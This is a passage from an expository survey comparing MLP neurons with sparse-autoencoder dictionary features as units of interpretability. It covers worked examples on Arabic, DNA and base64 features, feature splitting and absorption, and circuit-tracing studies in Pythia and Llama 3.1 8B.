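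A feature can have a negative coefficient for a neuron even though ReLU prevents negative activations. The coefficient means that when the feature is active, the neuron is less active than the rest of the reconstruction would imply. The layer therefore represents Arabic text partly through certain neurons being less active than usual, which can't be seen in the examples that activate a neuron most.

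Large coefficients on several neurons can be misleading, because those neurons may cancel each other out and leave one that closely tracks the feature. So the team also searched for the neuron whose activations correlated best with the feature's. They found neuron 489, which fires on a mixture of non-English languages. Arabic accounts for only a small part of its activity. Many of the tokens it raises most appear to be Russian or Korean, while its effect on Arabic tokens is barely positive on average and sometimes negative.

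Bricken and colleagues suggest that languages are good candidates for superposition because a token rarely belongs to two of them. But neuron 489 could instead have one broad role, such as detecting that the text isn't in English. It is also the nearest neuron to their Hebrew feature, with a correlation of just 0.1, which fits either explanation. The comparison clearly shows that there is no single Arabic neuron, but it is weaker evidence that the nearest neuron mixes unrelated things. The citations neuron is a better example of such mixing because its triggers include English dialogue.

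### The DNA feature

DNA is harder to explain as part of a broad category like "not English". Feature 2937 fires on long strings of the letters A, T, C and G. To test it, the team compared a string's probability if each letter were chosen at random from those four with its probability in the full dataset. They applied the test to at least two tokens at a time, because a token such as "CAT" also occurs outside DNA. The feature's activations had a correlation of 0.8 with the result, and all ten random examples with an activation above 6 were DNA sequences.

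Most of the examined disagreements between the test and the feature were errors in the test. For example, the test rejected "TGG AGT" because of the space, while the feature fired on it. The feature also fired on the punctuation before the letters in "5'-TCT", a standard way to begin a DNA sequence. That punctuation isn't DNA, but DNA should follow it, and switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting the letters. So "DNA comes next" would be a better description of the feature than "this is DNA".

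The neuron that correlates best with the feature is neuron 67, and DNA makes up a tiny part of its activity. The neuron with the largest coefficient in the feature's direction is a different one, neuron 227, which has no DNA among its top examples. By the end of a long DNA sequence, feature 2937 is the only active feature in the dictionary. At that point the autoencoder rebuilds all 512 neuron activations from a constant plus one direction:

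â = b_d + f d

Here f is the feature's activation and d is its direction. The layer as a whole therefore responds to DNA in a simple way, but someone examining one neuron at a time would hardly notice it.

Neel Nanda found that features were similarly spread across neurons when he repeated the experiment on another one-layer model, which used GELU. In a comment published with the study by Bricken and colleagues, he reports that for 4% of the features, a single neuron largely accounted for the feature's direction, and for another 4%, two to ten neurons did. The remaining 92% were spread across more neurons, which surprised him.

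### What happens when a feature is removed

To test whether a feature affects predictions, Bricken and colleagues ran the model up to the MLP layer, subtracted the feature's contribution on every token of a passage and let the model finish. If a is the vector of neuron activations, the altered vector is

a − f_i d_i

The rest of *a* stays the same, including anything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. In the paper's examples, removing the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and more so where the feature was more active. Removing it improved only predictions of punctuation that other scripts also use. In another test, the model received the numbers from 1 to 10 while the feature was fixed at its highest observed value. The model then produced text that matched the feature's supposed role instead of continuing to count.

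This ablation has a similar drawback to setting a neuron to zero. The subtraction comes after ReLU, so it can push activations below zero. For example, if a neuron's activation is 0.2, the feature's coefficient for that neuron is 0.1 and the feature's activation is 5, the result is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, which never occurs in the normal model. But it's hard to see why unnatural values alone would mainly damage the prediction of Arabic.

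The Arabic and DNA features also reappeared in a second model with different random starting weights, where their closest matches had correlations of 0.91 and 0.92. Across all features, the median correlation with the best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. A neuron's combination of roles seems to depend more on chance differences in training than a feature does.

The dictionary may also help explain the citations neuron. Anthropic lists HTTP requests among the things that have their own features, so the layer as a whole appears to distinguish them from citations and Korean. Showing that these features explain the neuron's behaviour would still require checking how much each one contributes to its activation. "Academic citations" may also cover more than one role at a finer resolution. For example, one feature fires mainly on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in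 references like "pone.0082392", and predicts the full stop that follows.

### How much of the layer the dictionary covers

A few well-chosen features could behave sensibly even if the rest of the dictionary were useless. Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced all the neuron activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured the model's loss. They compared the damage with that from switching off the whole MLP layer:

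share recovered = 1 − (L_dictionary − L) / (L_off − L)

Here L is the normal loss. If L were 3.00, and rose to 4.00 without the MLP layer and to 3.21 with the reconstruction, the dictionary would recover 79% of the layer's contribution. The dictionary of 4,096 features recovered this percentage, and one of 131,072 features recovered 94.5%.

An autoencoder can match the neurons' activations closely and still miss much of what the model uses. The layer's 512 activations feed into a residual stream of 128 coordinates, so there are at least 384 independent ways to change the activations without affecting the output. Reconstruction error counts these changes as much as the ones that do affect the output. Measuring the model's loss shows that the autoencoder also captured much of what the model uses.

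Still, 79% probably makes the dictionary look more complete than it is. Switching off the layer does so much harm that almost any replacement looks good. The team found that a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP layer could reach similarly high percentages. They also expect many rare features that each contribute little to the average. Arabic script, for example, is so rare that a dictionary could lose everything the layer contributes to predicting it and the total would barely change. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary covers any particular role of a mixed neuron.

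### Why training can favour a mixed neuron

Bricken and colleagues originally hoped to train models without polysemantic neurons. They trained neurons to fire alone, and in some models allowed only one neuron to be active at a time. This rules out superposition, because a feature can no longer be represented by its own combination of neurons, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

Their explanation is the toy model described earlier, in which a single on-off neuron lowers the loss from ¾ ln 3 to ln 2 by firing on two of four inputs instead of one. The loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. With n equally common inputs, of which the neuron fires on k, the average works out as

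loss = (k/n) ln k + ((n − k)/n) ln(n − k)

This is lowest when k is half of n, because an on-off signal carries the most information when it is on half the time.

The same arithmetic can favor neurons with four unrelated triggers. Suppose there are 2,048 equally common kinds of text, each followed by its own token, and 512 neurons, exactly one of which fires at a time. If each neuron covers four kinds, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. If 511 neurons cover one kind each and the last covers the remaining 1,537, the loss rises to (1,537/2,048) ln 1,537, or about 5.51.

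The result depends on how training measures error. Language models use the logarithmic loss above. An alternative is squared error, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the right token and 0 for the others). For four inputs, the two measures give:

| The neuron fires on | Logarithmic loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.39 | 0.75 |
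| A | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Squared error doesn't favor the mixed neuron. Sparse autoencoders use squared error, so Bricken and colleagues don't expect this particular pressure to produce mixed features in the dictionary.

The toy model doesn't show that the citations neuron arose this way. In the real model many neurons are active at once, and the Arabic and DNA results suggest that the layer gives features their own combinations of neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* also discusses other causes. For example, a layer can multiply two quantities x and y using neurons that respond to x + y and x − y. Someone who varied x and y separately would find that each neuron responds to both. The author concedes that this can't explain neurons with obviously unrelated triggers, and thinks superposition probably causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity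 in real models.

The model's small size limits what these results imply for larger models. It had only 512 neurons for everything in the Pile, from Korean to DNA, so one would expect them to mix unrelated features. Shone and Dunlap cite the study as one reason researchers turned away from neurons, but their own results for a model with 8 billion parameters are much more favourable to neurons. Size may not be the only factor. Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but that changes to its architecture raised the share to between 99% and 100% with the same model size and training data.

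## Base64 text in a shared neuron and in a dictionary feature

The neurons closest to the dictionary features for Arabic script and DNA hardly responded to the text those features detect. Base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits, is a better test because one neuron in the same one-layer model clearly responds to it, along with several other things. In 2022, Anthropic had also found a neuron that seemed to respond only to base64, in a model with a different activation function.

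### How base64 works

Programs use base64 to put arbitrary data, such as an image or an encryption key, into places that accept only plain text. Josefsson (2006), in *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*, gives the rules. An encoder takes three bytes (24 bits) at a time and cuts them into four groups of six bits. Each group is a number from 0 to 63, which the encoder replaces with one character from A–Z, a–z, 0–9, + and /, in that order. For the word "foo", this gives:

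| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Three bytes | 01100110 01101111 01101111 |
| Four groups of six bits | 011001 100110 111101 101111 |
| As numbers | 25, 38, 61, 47 |
| As characters | Z, m, 9, v |

In Base64, "foobar" becomes "Zm9vYmFy". If the last group has fewer than three bytes, equals signs fill the gap, so "f" becomes "Zg==".

A base64 string looks random, and a language model can rarely predict its next token exactly. But a model that recognises base64 can still improve its predictions by giving more probability to short mixtures of capitals, lowercase letters and digits, and less to English words.

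### The neuron that base64 shares with code and URLs

Bricken and colleagues looked for the neuron whose activations correlated best with their main base64 feature. They found neuron 470, which responds to base64 but also to code, HTML labels, parts of URLs and many other things. The neuron raises the logits of base64 tokens somewhat, but it raises those of other tokens, such as filename endings, much more.

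The neuron's inputs are consistent with a single broad role, since code, HTML, URLs and base64 are all text written for computers. Its outputs fit that role less well. Filename endings are common in code, HTML and URLs but are rarely the right continuation in the middle of a base64 string, so on base64 the neuron supports the wrong kind of token more than the right kind.

The small model might also represent these kinds of text in the same way. In that case the neuron would be as specific as anything in the layer, and it would seem mixed only because people distinguish between them. Comparing the neuron with the dictionary feature tests this possibility.

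### The base64 feature

Feature 2357, in the dictionary of 4,096 features, is quite specific to base64, and the tokens it promotes most are highly specific to it. Both the feature and neuron 470 depend on the same layer's activations. If one direction in the space of those activations picks out base64 but not code, HTML or URLs, then the layer as a whole distinguishes base64 from the other three, even though neuron 470 responds to all of them.

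The correlation between the neuron and the feature is only 0.18. The approximation used for the GPT-2 scores implies that if the neuron fired whenever the feature did, about 3% (0.18²) of its firings would coincide with the feature. Real activations vary in strength, so the true share could be quite different, but base64 is probably a small part of what this neuron does.

There is also causal evidence for the feature. Bricken and colleagues report that removing it lowers the probabilities of the tokens it should support, and that activating it artificially raises them. They also found a similar feature in their second model, with a correlation of 0.85. The evidence for neuron 470 consists of activations and logit weights.

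The comparison doesn't show that the layer uses superposition, because base64 could have a separate direction with or without it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that neurons can also become polysemantic when a model's feature directions are all perpendicular to one another but don't line up with the neurons.

### Why the base64 detector agrees poorly with the feature

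To check that the feature was specific to base64, Bricken and colleagues wrote a simple detector like those for Arabic script and DNA. Its score for a string s is

ln [P(s | base64) / P(s)]

For the numerator, they assume that each of the 64 characters is equally likely, so a string of n such characters has probability (1/64)ⁿ. For the denominator, they multiply together the frequencies of the string's tokens in the training data. With some invented frequencies, the scores look like this:

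| Token | Frequency in the data | P(s \| base64) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.02 | 0.0000038 | −8.6 |
| "zF" | 0.000001 | 0.00024 | 5.5 |
| "F9" | 0.000001 | 0.00024 | 5.5 |

The detector's correlation with feature 2357 was 0.38, compared with 0.74 and 0.8 for the Arabic and DNA tests. Bricken and colleagues attribute the lower correlation mostly to the detector. Hexadecimal, another encoding, writes each byte as two characters from 0–9 and A–F. These characters are also in the base64 alphabet, so a token such as "F9" could come from either encoding. The detector compares base64 only with ordinary text, so hexadecimal strings also score highly.

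The layer seems to distinguish base64 from hexadecimal, since hexadecimal has its own dictionary feature, number 3817. The distinction is easy to make on longer strings. If all characters in each encoding are equally likely, a given string of eight hexadecimal characters has probability (1/16)⁸ in hexadecimal and (1/64)⁸ in base64, so it is 65,536 times more likely in hexadecimal.

The feature also causes some of the disagreement, because it doesn't fire on single digits within base64 strings. The correlation of 0.38 therefore reflects both a detector that covers too much and a feature that covers slightly less than its label suggests. Recomputing the correlation without hexadecimal text would help separate the two effects. Until then, the examples from across the feature's activation range are better evidence of its specificity than the correlation is.

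### A neuron of its own in a SoLU model

A year before the dictionary study, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to train models whose neurons would be easier to understand in the first place. They replaced the usual activation function with one they called SoLU. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the inputs to the layer's neurons, neuron i has the activation

SoLU(x)_i = x_i · e^(x_i) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + …)

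The fraction is the softmax function. Its values add up to 1 across the layer, so a neuron with a large input reduces the activations of the others. In an ordinary model, each neuron's activation depends only on its own input. The aim was to discourage spreading a feature over many neurons and make the model more likely to give features their own neurons.

SoLU alone made neurons seem much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones that were 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by following SoLU with a LayerNorm step, which subtracts the average activation and divides by the standard deviation. The models then performed like ordinary ones within about 5% of their size.

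They came to think that LayerNorm partly undid what SoLU was for. Take a layer of eight neurons and two inputs of equal length, one concentrated on a single neuron and one spread over four:

| Input | After SoLU | Length after SoLU | After LayerNorm | Length after LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 on one neuron, 0 on seven | 3.55 and 0 | 3.55 | 2.65 and −0.38 | 2.83 |
| 2 on four neurons, 0 on four | 0.44 and 0 | 0.88 | 1 and −1 | 2.83 |

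SoLU shrinks the spread-out input to about a quarter of the size of the concentrated one. LayerNorm then makes them the same size again, apart from any rescaling that the model learns. Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the denominator of the softmax, since the denominator is the same for every neuron:

LayerNorm(SoLU(x)) = LayerNorm(x · e^x)

A model can therefore still spread a feature over several neurons as small activations that LayerNorm enlarges. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this at least partly explained why performance recovered, and took it as circumstantial evidence for superposition.

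A one-layer SoLU model has a neuron that appears to fire precisely on base64. It raises the scores of mixed-case tokens that rarely occur in words and lowers those of common English words. Its input and output match much better than neuron 470's, which suggests that base64 can have its own neuron in some models. The team that found it also found neurons for hexadecimal and for text in capitals, and the later dictionaries for the ReLU model contain features for both.

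The evidence that the SoLU neuron is monosemantic is weaker than it looks. Evaluators judged each neuron by the passages that activated it most, and a note added later to the paper expresses pessimism about what such passages can show. The researchers also examined activations before LayerNorm, while the rest of the model receives them after LayerNorm. For a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", one researcher sorted about 1,000 passages by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after LayerNorm than before. The result could be biased because he knew which passages were which. Still, the base64 neuron might have other roles hidden in the same way.

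### One base64 feature becomes three

The smallest dictionary for the one-layer model, with 512 features, has a single base64 feature, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary of 4,096 features has three base64 features, and the dictionary of 16,384 has many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

Feature 2357, which correlates with neuron 470, fires more on letters, while feature 2364 fires more on digits. Both raise the scores of largely the same tokens, except that the digit feature gives much lower scores to digits. Joshua Batson, who co-wrote the study, explained why in a Twitter thread under the name thebasepoint (2023). The tokenizer has tokens for pairs of digits and would normally encode a 7 followed by an 8 as the single token "78", so if the current token is just "7", the next one can't be "8".

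The model can use this to lower its loss slightly even when the string is random. Ten of the 64 characters are digits, so a model that ignored the tokenizer would give about 16% of the probability to tokens that begin with a digit. Moving that probability to the other tokens lowers the loss by ln(64/54), or about 0.17, wherever a lone digit occurs.

The remaining feature, 1544, seemed to fire on some strings and not others for no clear reason. The clue was that it fired strongly on "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. According to thebasepoint, Brian Chen then decoded all the examples on which the feature fired and got readable text every time, usually computer code.

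Base64 decodes in groups of four characters, and an excerpt can start partway through a group, so the researchers picked the substrings that gave the most readable characters. This choice could make noise look like text, but the same method produced no readable text from the top examples for the other two features. Readable text is also unlikely to appear by chance. Only 95 of the 256 possible bytes are printable ASCII characters, the basic set of letters, digits and punctuation. Twelve random base64 characters decode to nine bytes, and all nine would be printable about once in 7,500 tries.

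Distinguishing encoded ASCII text from encoded random data can also improve the model's predictions, because the encoded text is more predictable. Every ASCII byte begins with a zero bit, so the first of each group of four base64 characters must be a capital letter or a lowercase letter from a to f.

The same kind of split seems to occur in much larger models. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, hosts a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3.1 8B, including one that fires on long runs of base64-style characters. A second is labelled as firing on base64 with repeated two-letter tokens, and a third on text such as the contents of security certificates. Language models wrote these labels, so they may be inaccurate. Another language model labelled the certificate feature "Code/configuration files", which sounds more like neuron 470.

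### Whether a feature is one thing

Bricken and colleagues explain the split of one base64 feature into three by arguing that the model has many closely related features, which a small dictionary summarises. On this view, the single feature in the smallest dictionary coarsely describes the whole group, so the split need not mean that the feature is as mixed as a neuron. Features in such a group have similar directions because they raise the probabilities of similar tokens, which requires similar neuron activations.

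The digit feature gives this view some support. The autoencoder never receives the logits during training, yet this feature lowers the logits of exactly the tokens that the tokenizer rules out, which would be unlikely if the split were arbitrary. However, the tokenizer effect isn't specific to base64. The layer could have one direction for base64 and another for lone digits in any text, and the dictionary could have merged them into a feature for digits in base64.

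An autoencoder's training encourages such mergers. Suppose that these two directions are perpendicular, and that the layer activates the base64 direction at strength 1 on every base64 token and the digit direction at strength 1 on digits. Two dictionaries could then rebuild the activations perfectly:

| Dictionary features | Penalty on a letter | Penalty on a digit |
|---|---|---|
| "Base64" and "digit" | λ | 2λ |
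| "Base64 except digits" and "digit in base64" | λ | 1.41λ |

Training favors the solution in the lower row, although the upper row describes how the example was built. Researchers call this absorption, because the specific feature takes over some of the cases the general one would cover. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a feature for female names that stops firing on "Lily" once Lily has its own feature. Feature 2357 has the same kind of gap, since it covers base64 except for single digits.

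Shi and colleagues describe causal evidence for absorption elsewhere, from an experiment on Gemma 2 2B. A feature for words that begin with S did not fire on "short", but a feature for the word itself did. Removing the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits, while removing any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reports that absorption becomes more common as dictionaries get larger and sparser, and that splitting also increases with sparsity. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains absorption and splitting as ways of turning a hierarchy into categories that never occur together, which a sparse dictionary can represent more stably.

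A dictionary can even split a feature that has no finer structure. Shi and colleagues cite a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with two underlying features, each of which produced a round cloud of points in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features had a lower total of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best two-feature dictionary. So finding three base64 features in a dictionary is not enough to show that the model has three.

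Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, use the base64 split to introduce their argument that no dictionary size gives a complete set of indivisible features. They moved features from larger dictionaries for GPT-2 small into smaller ones. Some of the moved features, such as one for "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary and generally improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. Others mostly repeated what it already contained. They also trained an autoencoder on the feature directions, which broke down a feature for Einstein, for example, into parts for science, fame and Germany. Shi and colleagues note that this second experiment analysed only the directions and did not test whether the model uses the parts.

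Some newer methods try to learn broad and narrow features together. *Tree SAE* (2026), for instance, treats splitting as a fault and organises features into a hierarchy. But imposing a hierarchy doesn't show that the model has one, as Shi and colleagues point out about an earlier method of this type.

Elhage and colleagues noticed that a hexadecimal neuron in a small SoLU model seemed to split into several neurons in a larger one, each for a particular character, such as "3" in hexadecimal. They did not study this in detail, but it suggests that a larger model, like a larger dictionary, can have finer units.

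The base64 feature is still less mixed than neuron 470. Letters, digits and encoded text within base64 are parts of one recognisable category, and the three features that cover them predict mostly the same tokens. The neuron also responds to code and HTML, and mainly predicts something else. The difference doesn't depend on giving the dictionary more units than the layer has neurons. The smallest dictionary has 512 features for 512 neurons, and it still has a base64 feature, although the model has no such neuron. The dictionary has one advantage in this comparison, because it can leave part of the layer's activity unexplained, while the neurons have to account for all of it.

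## Testing neurons against dictionary features as units of analysis

In the one-layer model, dictionary features were easier to interpret than neurons, both for base64 and in Jermyn's blinded scoring. Researchers soon made similar comparisons in deeper models, and features usually did better. But several of these studies compared features with something other than MLP neurons. When Arora and colleagues compared features with MLP neurons in 2026, their advantage disappeared on the task where it had been clearest.

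### Early comparisons in Pythia and Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They used OpenAI's scoring method, with GPT-4 writing the descriptions and GPT-3.5 predicting activations from them. In early layers, features scored far higher than the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions, or directions from two standard statistical methods. This advantage shrank with depth and almost vanished in the final layer.

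Results from the residual stream are weak evidence about MLP neurons, because the stream has no privileged basis and its coordinates were no easier to interpret than random directions.

On MLP layers, Cunningham and colleagues report "mixed success". Many features scored higher than neurons, but many others never activated, especially beyond the early layers. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half the features might be active enough to score, which leaves fewer usable features than neurons. A few clear features can easily score higher than the average neuron while leaving out much of what the layer does. Even in the residual stream, where training worked better, the dictionaries lost information. Replacing the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with their reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40, which is a loss increase of ln(40/25), or about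 0.47.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model, and checked whether the features merely copied neurons. For 82% of features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of at most 0.3, according to the discussion of *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique on the forum LessWrong. Templeton and colleagues concluded that most features had no strongly correlated neuron. The critic found this claim confusing and the correlations remarkably high.

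A correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a neuron that has only one role. Suppose a neuron fires on 1,000 tokens about sport and on nothing else, and a feature fires on the 90 of them that concern rowing. By the approximation used for the GPT-2 scores, their correlation is

90 / √(1,000 × 90) = 0.3

A neuron that fired on rowing and 910 unrelated tokens would have the same correlation with the feature. Larger dictionaries tend to have narrower features, which lowers the correlations further. The critique estimates that even the smallest dictionary for Claude had at least 30 features for every number in its input. The 82% figure therefore shows that most features aren't copies of neurons, but it is weaker support for Anthropic's broader statement at the time that each neuron helps represent many concepts.

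### Finding a circuit

Interpretability scores measure how well a description fits a unit. Circuit tracing is instead used to find the few units that are responsible for a behaviour on a given set of prompts. One common test is subject–verb agreement, which Yao and colleagues studied in Pythia-1B using the choice between "is" and "are". The prompts come in pairs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let m be the model's preference for the correct verb, such as the correct verb's logit minus the incorrect verb's.

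Swapping in a unit's activation from the paired prompt shows its effect on m, but this takes a separate run for every unit, so researchers usually estimate the effect from a gradient:

estimated effect = (a_paired − a) × ∂m/∂a

Here a is the unit's activation and ∂m/∂a is the rate at which m changes with a. A single backward pass gives this rate for every unit. The units with the largest estimated effects form the circuit.

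The estimates only decide which units to include. To test the circuit, the researcher runs the real model with every other unit fixed at its average over the dataset. Write m(M) for the average preference of the full model, m(C) for its preference when only the circuit works normally, m(rest) for its preference when everything except the circuit works normally, and m(∅) for its preference when every unit is fixed at its average. Then

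faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

If the full model scores 4.0, the circuit 3.3, the rest of the model 0.85, and the model with everything fixed 0.5, then faithfulness is 2.8/3.5, or 0.8, and completeness is 0.35/3.5, or 0.1. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside the circuit can do the task.

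### Features against coordinates in Pythia-70M

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) applied these measures to Pythia-70M using four types of sentence, including "The secretaries near the cars" and "The athlete that the managers like". Fewer than 100 features explained most of the model's preference for the correct verb, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. Fixing the values of a few features was enough to eliminate the preference, but it took hundreds of neurons to do the same. Crowdworkers also rated features as significantly more interpretable than neurons.

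Features also seemed more useful for editing a model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. On balanced data, it identified profession correctly only 61.9% of the time. Removing the features that a person judged irrelevant to profession raised its accuracy to 88.5%, while removing neurons instead raised it to 75.5%.

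However, a footnote defines "neuron" as any coordinate of the model's internal vectors, whether or not it comes straight after an activation function. The study's dictionaries cover attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, so the units for an MLP layer are the 512 coordinates of its output, which have no privileged basis, rather than its 2,048 neurons. The large circuits therefore provide little evidence about those 2,048 neurons.

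The comparison also somewhat favored the features, because whatever an autoencoder fails to reconstruct at one place in the model counts as a single error unit, although it is a vector of 512 numbers. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair to the neurons, so they also tested feature circuits without error units. Removing the error units for MLP and attention outputs did limited damage, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

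### Using neuron activations and a better estimate

Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B. For each sentence type, they chose the circuit using 300 pairs of prompts and tested it on 40 others. They made two changes to the usual method.

The first change was to use MLP neuron activations instead of the coordinates of the MLP output. This alone gave the hundredfold reduction in circuit size mentioned earlier. Effects were also more concentrated, so the few activations with the largest effects accounted for more of the behaviour. But the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the feature circuits.

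The other change was in how each unit's effect was estimated. A gradient describes only very small changes, so an estimate based on it can be badly wrong for a large one. For example, SiLU is almost flat at −1.28, so its gradient there is about zero. If the paired prompt moves the input from −1.28 to 3, the estimated change is also about zero, but the output rises by about 3.1. Marks and colleagues reduced this error by averaging the gradient over ten points between the two activations. This method, called integrated gradients, requires ten backward passes.

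*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) instead changes how the backward pass treats certain operations. Arora and colleagues developed this approach independently at about the same time. For SiLU, RelP replaces the gradient with the ratio of output to input, which is 0.22 at −1.28. In the example above, it predicts a rise of about 0.9, which is still far too low but is enough to identify the unit as relevant. RelP also treats attention weights and the scaling factor in each normalisation step as constants.

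Gated neurons need a further correction because their activation is roughly the product of two readings of the same input. If the readings are 3 and 2, the product is 6, but multiplying each reading by its gradient and adding the results gives 6 + 6 = 12. RelP halves the gradient so that the total credit stays at 6.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked the estimates against the measured effects of replacing activations, using 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to work out who receives an object. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for estimates from the plain gradient and 0.956 for RelP's.

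With both changes, Arora and colleagues reached almost perfect faithfulness and completeness with about 200 neurons. The results from the three studies compare as follows:

| Study | Model | Units | Approximate circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M | Features | Under 100 for most of the behaviour |
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M | Coordinates of outputs and residual stream | 1,500 for half of the behaviour |
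| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, with RelP | Pythia-70M | Features | 100 for most of the behaviour |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, with RelP | Pythia-70M | Coordinates of outputs and residual stream | 1,500 for half of the behaviour |
| Arora and colleagues, with RelP | Llama 3.1 8B | MLP neuron activations | 200 for nearly all of the behaviour |

RelP alone did not remove the gap in Pythia-70M, so the choice of units seems to matter most. The studies also used different models, and Llama's gated neurons could be better suited to small circuits than Pythia's ungated ones. But the hundredfold difference between activations and outputs appeared within Llama. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, neuron activations also performed about as well as features.

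In these counts, the same neuron at two token positions is two units. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so a five-token prompt has about 2.3 million candidates, and 200 is less than 0.01% of them. The connections are much less sparse. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 connections between them to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

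### Steering neurons in a two-step question

Arora and colleagues also studied how the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. An earlier Anthropic study had found these steps in a Claude model by using units similar to dictionary features.

For the Dallas question, 257 neurons each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens. The researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name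 the capitals of other states.

Neuron 8079 in layer 23 had a large effect on its own. Its description mentions the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The researchers multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 on 50 questions about state capitals, and in most cases they could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

This is good causal evidence that some neurons have the roles their descriptions suggest, at least on these questions. It is weaker evidence about the typical neuron in the circuit, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons whose descriptions made sense to them and left out the other 234. They could also choose the multiplier for each group, and a factor of −4 or 4 can produce activations that rarely occur in normal use.

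### A role on one task and a role across all text

Faithfulness and completeness are averages over the prompts for a single task, so they don't measure what a neuron does on other inputs. In the worked example at the start, neurons A and B together identify chess, but A also fires on recipes and B on weather reports. If the prompts covered only chess and subjects that activate neither neuron, a circuit of A and B could have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0 even though both neurons are polysemantic. The same limit applies to circuits of features.

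Some neurons in the Llama circuits clearly have roles beyond a single task. Arora and colleagues removed 12 by hand because they appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. These neurons are always active, so their presence in the state-capitals circuit shows nothing specific about what they do.

For the agreement task, the researchers examined the top examples and automatic descriptions of the neurons in a circuit of 500 units. Some neurons fit the task well. Neuron 4140 in layer 17 activates positively on plural nouns in several languages. Others are harder to classify. Neuron 13476 in layer 30 activates positively at the end of English phrases that join two names, such as "Chen and Sandino", and negatively on plural nouns and verbs in other languages. Two joined names take a plural verb, so both signs may relate to grammatical number. The description of neuron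 8600 in layer 25 mentions the word "Times" for one sign and words that introduce lists for the other, and neither is obviously related to agreement.

Addition allows a more precise test because a program can compute the property a neuron seems to track. Arora and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and calculated how much each neuron contributed to each answer. They measured how often a neuron contributed more to a random sum with a given last digit than to a random sum without it. A neuron unrelated to that digit would do so 50% of the time.

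Neuron 10677 in layer 21 reached 99.9% for sums ending in 1 when its activation was negative. Its automatic description is about the word "and" before lists. On this task alone, it would look like a dedicated neuron for a last digit of 1, but it may do something different in ordinary text. The description could also be wrong. Ablating the neuron separately on sums and on lists would help decide between these explanations.

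Two apparently different roles of neuron 10436 in layer 28 may be the same. With negative activations, the neuron reached 99.0% for sums ending in 7, and its description mentions years such as 2017 and 1797, with the first three digits marked as the active token. In both cases the next token should be 7, so the neuron may simply help the model write a 7. The description of its positive activations mentions days of the week, and on the addition task these activations were moderately associated with sums ending in 6.

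### Dictionaries for models with random weights

Another objection is to the interpretability scores that first made features look better than neurons. An autoencoder might get similar scores on a model that has learned nothing.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers replaced each weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, then trained autoencoders on the residual stream. In some versions they kept the trained token embeddings, and in others they randomised those too. They also tested the untrained models from the start of Pythia's training.

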